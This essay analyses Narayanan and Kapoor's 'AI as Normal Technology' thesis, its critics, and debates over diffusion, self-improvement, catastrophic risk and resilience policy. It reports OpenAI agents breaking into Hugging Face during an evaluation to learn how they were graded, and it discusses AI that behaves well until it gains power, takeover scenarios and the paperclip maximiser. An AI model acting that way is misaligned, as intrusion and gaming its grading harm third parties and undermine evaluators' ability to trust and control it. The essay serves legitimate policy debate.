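# Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" and the Case Against Putting Catastrophe First in AI Safety

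## What do Narayanan and Kapoor claim, and how much depends on AI changing society slowly?

*AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, about what artificial intelligence will do to society and what governments should do about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform the economy, but only over decades, and that people and institutions can keep it under control as it does. They oppose a view common among AI companies and researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could do great harm and how to prevent it. On that view, AI will soon grow into superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, and policy should first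 aim to keep it from taking over. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and they want policy to address first the harm that people and organisations do with AI.

### From *AI Snake Oil* to a theory of AI's future

Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. They became known for debunking claims about AI in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, and in a 2024 book of the same title, which reading notes from Aalborg University describe as a widely cited critique of AI hype.

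Their dispute with people who put catastrophe first goes back to the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training language models more powerful than GPT-4. In a newsletter post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that misinformation, work and safety were the right things to worry about, but complained that the letter's writers had chosen a speculative version of each worry over the version already hurting people. They worried less about floods of machine-made propaganda than about careless reliance on chatbots, as when the news site CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. They also thought containment was a poor fit for language models, which cost far less to build than nuclear weapons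 and which many people already knew how to build.

In May 2023 a second open letter, one sentence long, put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do much earlier. They also questioned whether the signatories meant it, since anyone who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should be shutting down data centres. They supposed that most signatories thought such an AI would require a further scientific advance, and argued that in that case the harms already under way deserved priority. That conclusion is hasty, because a danger some years off can still need years of preparation, and the three writers themselves endorsed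 precaution against risks that had not yet appeared.

The 2025 essay turned these objections into a positive account. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of imminent superintelligence, and readers have treated the two as rivals ever since. The timing was a coincidence, since a Knight Institute symposium determined the essay's release date. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they would rename their newsletter after the essay and expand the argument into a book for publication in 2027. With the new name, they planned to write less about what AI was currently doing and more about its medium-term future.

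### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal technology" to make three claims. They describe current AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people should keep control of it. They offer the prediction as the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

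The word "normal" has caused Narayanan and Kapoor trouble. They explain in the guide that they never meant "mundane" or "predictable", since cars and social media were also normal technologies and nobody foresaw the effects these would have on society. In an ideal world, they write, "AI as Technology" would have been the better title. They also say that the core of the thesis is a causal claim so weak that many readers find it almost a tautology. The claim is that AI does good and harm where people deploy it, many steps after it is developed in the lab, and that society can intervene at many points along the way.

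Combining a description, a prediction and a prescription in one phrase has drawbacks, though. A reader can accept the description but reject the prediction, and no event can refute the prescription. If a company hands its business over to an AI and it goes badly, Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that they advised against it.

The essay covers five kinds of risk and leaves out military AI. The five are accidents; arms races, in which competitors deploy AI with too little oversight; misuse by people with ill intent; misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user without any ill-intentioned person being involved; and systemic risks, which are large harms short of catastrophe, such as inequality, job loss and concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal, systemic risks matter far more than the rest. They call catastrophic misalignment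 "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They want policy to aim at resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will change society slowly starts by splitting "progress in AI" into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require new habits, forms of organisation and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden leap in invention need not produce a sudden leap in diffusion.

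Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is factory electrification, which they take from the economist Paul A. David. He found that for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors spread widely without a visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The gains came when they realised that electric power could be delivered wherever a machine stood, and rearranged whole factories around the production line. This changed how they hired, trained and supervised people, and each industry had to experiment to find what worked for it.

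Where mistakes are dangerous, caution adds further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour to make decisions about them, in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique. To show what goes wrong with more complex models, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave physicians too many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which reveals the diagnosis in old records but isn't available for a patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet.

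For generative AI, the essay relies on a survey from August 2024. About 40% of American adults were using it, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875 percentage points. The estimated productivity gain is always a quarter of the share of hours, so on this estimate productivity can rise only as fast as hours of use do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor draw from such figures the rule that "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

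That last example is weaker evidence than they suggest. Use of the thinking models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Some of what looked like slow-changing human habit must therefore have been clumsy product design, which a company can fix in one release.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, discusses a chart of daily AI spending per researcher at OpenAI that looks very different from the work-hours estimate. Spending was near zero in February, about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Spending doesn't measure work hours, and a laboratory that builds AI is a very unusual workplace, but it is the workplace that the most prominent critics of the diffusion argument have in mind.

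### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to the essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its first objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital buys a sepsis tool after long meetings and staff training, while a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve.

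Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, a majority of doctors used AI, but many used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different things, and both are old enough to be weak evidence about medical practice in late 2026.

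The AI Futures Project's scenario depends little on how quickly doctors adopt AI. It requires early adoption only by the AI laboratories themselves, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and their staff know the technology better than anyone, so most of the barriers in the essay do not apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude the military from their analysis from the start, so their evidence of slow diffusion does not cover one of the three actors their critics care about most. This objection would hold even if the comparison with electrification were entirely right about the economy.

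Another objection accepts that AI may change society slowly but disputes that this makes it normal. Change can take fifty years and still be unprecedented, and electricity took decades to reshape factories, but that does not show that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI able to run a company like Apple. Society would have to debate whether such a system was conscious and whether to free it and give it legal rights, so "normal" seems an odd way to describe it.

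Narayanan would partly agree. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called a future in which AI owns and runs companies already dystopian, whether or not the AI does what its makers intend. He says people should refuse to build that future. On this point, then, the prediction that AI will stay normal depends on people following his advice.

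### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

The AI Futures Project's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 2025, the group expected this loop to start within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that any claim about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. The loop would start inside the laboratories, and a resulting superintelligence could help remove the remaining barriers, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group also doubts that the outside world sets a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the group attributes the delay to how inefficiently AI learns from data, which can improve.

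The 2025 essay briefly addresses unbounded speedups in AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that these were perhaps possible, but they thought automation was more likely to rise gradually than through a single breakthrough. The AI Futures Project replies that its own forecast has no single breakthrough moment either. It argues that exponential change is continuous but can still be dangerously fast.

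That September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they had said so little about self-improvement. They argued that the limits on AI's power mostly lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They claimed that their framework would hold even if AI did improve itself. They are more cautious in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

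In his July 2026 ICML talk, Narayanan moved the caution from the footnote to the first of his three main arguments. He said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He then argued that self-improvement would not cause that discontinuity by itself. A company that announces self-improvement might mean only that a model proposed thousands of tweaks and software kept the ones that worked, which he calls glorified hyperparameter search (the automatic tuning of a model's settings). Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which brings about the others. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for clinical trials,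 which can take 10–15 years and thousands of patients.

Such bottlenecks are less firm than the example suggests, as Narayanan and Kapoor know. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the November announcement of their new research organisation, STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask whether computer simulation and regulatory reform could make drug testing faster. Both camps, then, expect the bottlenecks to ease eventually. They disagree about whether institutions will ease them over decades or a superintelligence will do it in a few years.

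Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, if AI speeds up a share p of some work by a factor s, the whole gets faster by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). If AI does half the work of AI research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes not quite twice as fast. If it does nine tenths of the work at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast, which few people would call normal. Which side the law supports therefore depends on p, which nobody has measured yet.

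### Two papers, two rejections

Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run an experiment that bears on this share. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on research with no fixed score to improve, because agents already do well when software can check the result. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each paper, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's work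 as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6 one got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering better than most of the team had predicted. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and got past all but one of the technical obstacles. Their problem was poor judgement. They came up with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, tried them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half their credits unused. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction, and both papers ended up over the conference's page limit.

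The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a public position to defend, as they admit in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, where they call the findings tentative. But their team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and others who do not all share the pair's expectations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one task. Earlier tests are also consistent with these findings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks when time was short but lost to them when it was long.

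One result is a possible problem for the authors' argument. The AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human graders later criticized. If software could reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use its judgments to train agents, and open-ended research would become another task where software can check the work. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether software can do this, because both papers in their test were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

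These rejections contrast with AI's record in mathematics the same year. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) rates this and other results from that summer as comparable to the work of PhD researchers, but says that, as of August, AI models were nowhere near the level of experienced academic mathematicians.

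This fits the line Narayanan draws between checkable and open-ended work, since mathematicians can check a finished proof step by step. It fits his remarks on creativity less easily, because the disproof had to be devised before anyone could check it. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific invention. He allowed a few exceptions, especially in narrow domains such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which include the unit distance conjecture.

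The important unknown about AI self-improvement is how far AI can advance on checkable work alone. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much developing leading models depends on open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect checkable work to yield efficiency gains but not an intelligence explosion. They plan to keep repeating the test with newer models.

### Which conclusions need slowness

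The argument about jobs depends most on AI changing society slowly. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer would get through one and a half times as much work, which is a large gain but no reason to expect the profession to vanish. The calculation changes if AI spreads quickly into deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adjustment will take decades is meant to show that it won't.

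Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about safety are largely different from their economic ones, and that a reader can consistently accept their economics and reject their view of risk. But two of their safety arguments depend at least partly on slow adoption. They trust regulators to head off arms races partly because they have seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. They also expect organisations to catch misaligned systems early because an AI must prove itself on low-stakes tasks before anyone trusts it with high-stakes ones, though a firm in a hurry can skip that step.

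Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of the labour market but rejected their account of risk. They explained that slow diffusion supports only their account of the labour market. Their view of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to strengthen its defences.

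## Are catastrophic risks too speculative to set the priorities?

Slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, so Narayanan and Kapoor need another reason for putting inequality and job loss ahead of catastrophe. They argue that nobody knows whether the worst risks from AI are real, and that governments should not base their priorities on a guess.

Google DeepMind's safety plan illustrates the priority that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute, although their essay came out the same month and was not a reply to it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) address only "severe harms", meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. For most risks they recommend a strategy of "observe and mitigate": release the technology in stages, watch what goes wrong, then tighten the safeguards. They reject this strategy for severe harms because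 the first failure observed could be the catastrophe. Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced the same problem when they worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out by calculation.

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. It leaves out "structural risks", harms that emerge from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Most of the harms that trouble Narayanan and Kapoor are structural. Shah and colleagues write that other risks are important too, but that a developer can do little about structural ones, which often require new norms or institutions. It is sensible for a company to divide the work this way. The division becomes a ranking of society's priorities only when people ask governments to adopt it, as the signatories of the one-sentence letter did in 2023 when they called extinction risk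 a global priority.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk depends on whether the uncertainty is about existing facts or about how the future will unfold. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on a collision course or not, so the 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements settled the question. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing how open the future is, and better measurements won't remove that uncertainty. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor count the asteroid as a speculative risk but not nuclear war, and they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

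A risk can be speculative by this definition and still deserve attention, so the definition alone is no reason to put catastrophic misalignment last. Astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by measuring it more carefully, and by this definition the natural response to misalignment is also more research.

To show why the true probability of catastrophic misalignment might be zero, Narayanan and Kapoor take up the "paperclip maximiser". In this thought experiment somebody tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the goal literally, works out that power and resources would help, and ends by turning everything people need to survive into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such an AI would fail the low-stakes tests that come before anyone gives it that much power. If a robot with orders to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored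 traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. (An AI that behaved well only until it had power would pass these early tests, which is a problem for methods of control.)

The AI Futures Project answers with a 2025 incident in which the social network X updated its chatbot Grok with instructions to avoid political correctness, and Grok declared itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The episode counts against the assumption that companies test their systems before releasing them. It is poor evidence that an over-literal AI could rise unnoticed to a position of power, since people noticed Grok's behavior within hours.

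Events in 2026 damaged that assumption further. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This is uncomfortably close to the robot that steals the paperclips, and the theft happened during the early test itself. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and this part of the incident is what the paperclip reply predicts.

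The AI Futures Project also disputes the definition. It argues that a god with complete foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, as with the asteroid. Human forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but calls this a difference of degree.

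Narayanan and Kapoor had used nearly the same words a year earlier, writing in a 2024 newsletter essay that the lack of comparable past events for AI was "a matter of degree, not kind". The sharp line between speculative and other risks is therefore hard to defend. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some estimates have too little support for policy to rely on them, and this claim leads to most of the same conclusions.

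### What is behind the numbers

Numerical estimates of existential risk from AI are still prominent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using such numbers and consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

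A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, called a "reference class", as insurers do with car accidents. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. A forecaster can also derive the probability from a model. This works for asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physicists can calculate the size that would cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

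That leaves personal judgement, and informed people disagree widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median "superforecaster", someone with training and a strong record in predicting events such as elections, gave 0.38%.

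A product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor like forecasts of AI progress, but they argue that a good record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare events can be trusted. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet the two forecasters' scores would differ only on the few events with true probabilities under 1%, and only slightly there. With a floor of ε, the average gap under the usual logarithmic score is around ε². The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse of its square, so it is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million for a floor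 of 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less even-handed about bias in forecasts. They list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as that AI safety attracts people who already fear AI, but set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They justify this by arguing that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict what others may do.

### A policy that costs five units

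An invented example shows how much the case for a policy can depend on an unreliable probability estimate. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a policy costing 5 units would cut its probability by a tenth, say from 10% to 9%. If the probability without the policy is p, the policy averts 0.1 × p × 1,000, or 100p, units of expected harm. It breaks even when p is 5%.

| Estimated risk | Expected harm averted | After the policy's cost |
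|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | +5 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 |
| 3% (median AI expert in the tournament) | 3 | −2 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.38 | −4.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | −4.9 |

The decision therefore depends on whose estimates the government uses. Neither median in the tournament would justify the policy. But *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That is at least twice the probability needed to justify the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions.

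But a government that rejects this policy because the estimates are unreliable acts just as it would if it believed the risk was below 5%. The AI Futures Project's most persuasive complaint is that Narayanan and Kapoor treat great uncertainty almost as confidence that all is well.

Narayanan and Kapoor have two good answers. The result also depends on how bad one thinks the catastrophe would be. At 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the policy breaks even at a risk of 0.05%. Some people count every future life that extinction would prevent, which makes nearly any policy worthwhile at nearly any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

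Their other answer is that the policy's effect is also a guess, including whether it raises or lowers the risk. If a restriction on AI raised a 10% risk of catastrophe by a tenth, to 11%, it would do 10 units of harm on top of its cost, and the people most afraid of AI would have the most reason to oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. But a reader commenting on the 2024 essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what raises it.

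This difficulty is smaller for measures with small downsides. If the policy's downside were 0.05 units, it would break even at a probability of 0.05%, and most people in the tournament could support it without agreeing on anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in both essays, drawing on liberal political philosophy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people the ban disadvantages, and an expert's feeling that the risk is 10% is a weak one. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against AI entrenching discrimination would pass the same test, since people also dispute what counts as discrimination. More fundamentally,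 the principle applies only to coercion, so it could rule out a licensing scheme but has no bearing on how much public money should go to research on misalignment.

### Harms that require no takeover

Besides inequality, job loss and concentrated power, the systemic risks that Narayanan and Kapoor would put first include entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, the erosion of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. These risks arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests, and AI amplifies weaknesses that society already has, so they don't require a new kind of machine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and socialism rose in response.

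Narayanan and Kapoor say that systemic risks become far more important than catastrophic ones *if* AI is normal technology. This condition matters because a median forecast like theirs is a poor guide to catastrophes. A house does not burn down in the median year, but people still insure it. Ranking systemic risks first requires believing either that abnormal outcomes are very unlikely or that society can do little about them, and a median forecast does not show that either is true.

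In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions that chatbots encourage by flattering and agreeing with their users) as recent examples of harm that surprised most observers. AI's widely predicted manipulation of elections, by contrast, had not materialised by September 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should prepare to adapt instead of relying on prediction. But the same record is also a problem for their ranking of risks, because the failed forecast about elections concerned a systemic risk with plenty of precedent.

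The AI Futures Project gives social trust as an example. Nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen it, and nobody has a precise model of how it would do either, so the danger is speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standards. The group still thinks the danger is quite plausible, and wants AI takeover judged as leniently. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they have better precedents, because past technologies have damaged societies in these ways. Those precedents make systemic harm more likely than takeover, but they do not show that it is the greater risk overall once we account for how much more harm a takeover would do.

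The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to avoid the choice. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms wear society down until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have weakened the world when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh therefore wants researchers to give the build-up of social harms as much attention as the failure of a superintelligence.

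Narayanan and Kapoor say that their own shift of focus roughly matches this distinction, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism" even without attackers. They also doubt that systemic harms would be existential. This makes their claim easier to believe, since societies have recovered from a great deal, but it means they can't argue, as Kasirzadeh can, that accumulated harms could end civilisation and so deserve a high priority even from people who care only about extinction.

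Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much to the AI industry. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects that the word "normal" implies that progress is inevitable, which hides both who holds power over the technology and the fact that people can refuse it.

### Waiting for proof

The AI Futures Project sees Narayanan and Kapoor as "base-raters", a term the economist Tyler Cowen used on 3 March 2020 when describing two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Base-raters observed that most of the world changes slowly most of the time, and doubted the very bad scenarios even if they couldn't say exactly why. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The AI Futures Project recalls how often people said at the time that there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic.

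The comparison shows that a lack of proof is not evidence of safety. It is a weaker guide to AI, because by March 2020 doctors were counting Covid cases, people were already dying, and pandemics had happened before. The group concedes that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people act on their best guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about the distant future. They decline to plan for whatever follows the world they describe, and compare doing so to planning for electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which nobody could usefully have done. The AI Futures Project guesses from this analogy that Narayanan and Kapoor have a delay of 50 to 100 years in mind, and replies that people today wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and prescribed fewer antibiotics. These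 examples show that early action can help when a danger is reasonably well understood, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic risk from AI is not.

Shah and colleagues take a position between the two. They admit that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, so they prepare only for dangers from capabilities they can foresee arriving, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later research. This approach works only if AI doesn't improve in sudden large jumps. They assume it won't, though they allow that progress could become very fast. So even a leading laboratory's safety team sets some risks aside as too speculative. But the team prepares for much more capable AI than Narayanan and Kapoor would, because it thinks AI that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most mental work could plausibly arrive by 2030.

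By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had themselves called for urgent action on one danger before the evidence was conclusive. In their essay on loss-of-control incidents, they write that AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that the evidence justifies acting even though "we cannot yet be certain". They still reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They want society to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

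### Ten to one?

The two sides also disagree about which research is neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI safety research focused heavily on harmful capabilities, and they proposed more funding for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project called this claim astonishing. It said that papers at major AI conferences on "normal" concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one.

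The group gives no count of papers to support that ratio, but it does document a separate comparison of staff. Microsoft reported over 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024. The group compared this with a late-2022 estimate of 300 researchers worldwide working on existential risk and technical alignment, which was projected to reach 500 by 2025. It assumed that a quarter of those 500 would work at companies, which makes 125. By this estimate, Microsoft alone had about three times as many people working on responsible AI as all companies together had working on existential risk and technical alignment. As a check, the group guessed that OpenAI's former alignment team of 25 made up 10–20% of all corporate alignment researchers, which implies a total of 125 to 250. With 250 researchers, the ratio falls to 1.6 to one.

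So the imbalance is probably real, but "ten to one" isn't reliable enough to quote as a measurement. The ratio also bears on a slightly different question from the one Narayanan and Kapoor raised. Their main example of neglected research was how people who mean harm use AI in practice, about which they found a "striking dearth of knowledge". More papers on fairness or misalignment would not fill that gap.

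## Would resilience protect people better than restricting powerful AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means building defences against people who misuse AI. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls on chips, or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation is impractical to enforce and leaves society more exposed when it fails.

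### Preparing for shocks

Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish four ways of governing a new technology. A government can analyse the risks beforehand, take precautions, make people liable for harm, or build resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient society accepts that a shock will change it and tries to keep its core values and functions as it adapts. Marchant and Stevens argue that risk analysis and precaution work poorly for AI because its risks are hard to determine before anyone deploys it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They think liability works better, but it is often unclear what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits can hold back useful development.

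Much of the work of building resilience has to happen before anything goes wrong. The theft of a closed model's parameters, for example, is a shock that may not hurt anybody right away. Resilience should make harm less likely after such a shock and limit the damage if harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures they recommend into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If superintelligence is possible |
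|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, equitable labour markets | Still helps |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
| Defending against particular harms | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, help for defenders to adopt AI | Still helps |
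| Spreading AI and authority over it | Open model releases, wide access for defenders, several competing regulators | May make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies, which should help however AI develops. They are more guarded about spreading AI widely, and recommend that governments stay ready to change course as they do it. Open-weight models limit how far governments can change course, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

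### Marketing or fraud?

AI companies try to prevent misuse partly by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't be the main defence, because a model often lacks the information that would show a request is harmful. Their standard example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In a March 2024 newsletter essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they reported that language models had written persuasive phishing emails in their small tests. But such an email may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model isn't given. To refuse phishing emails reliably, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

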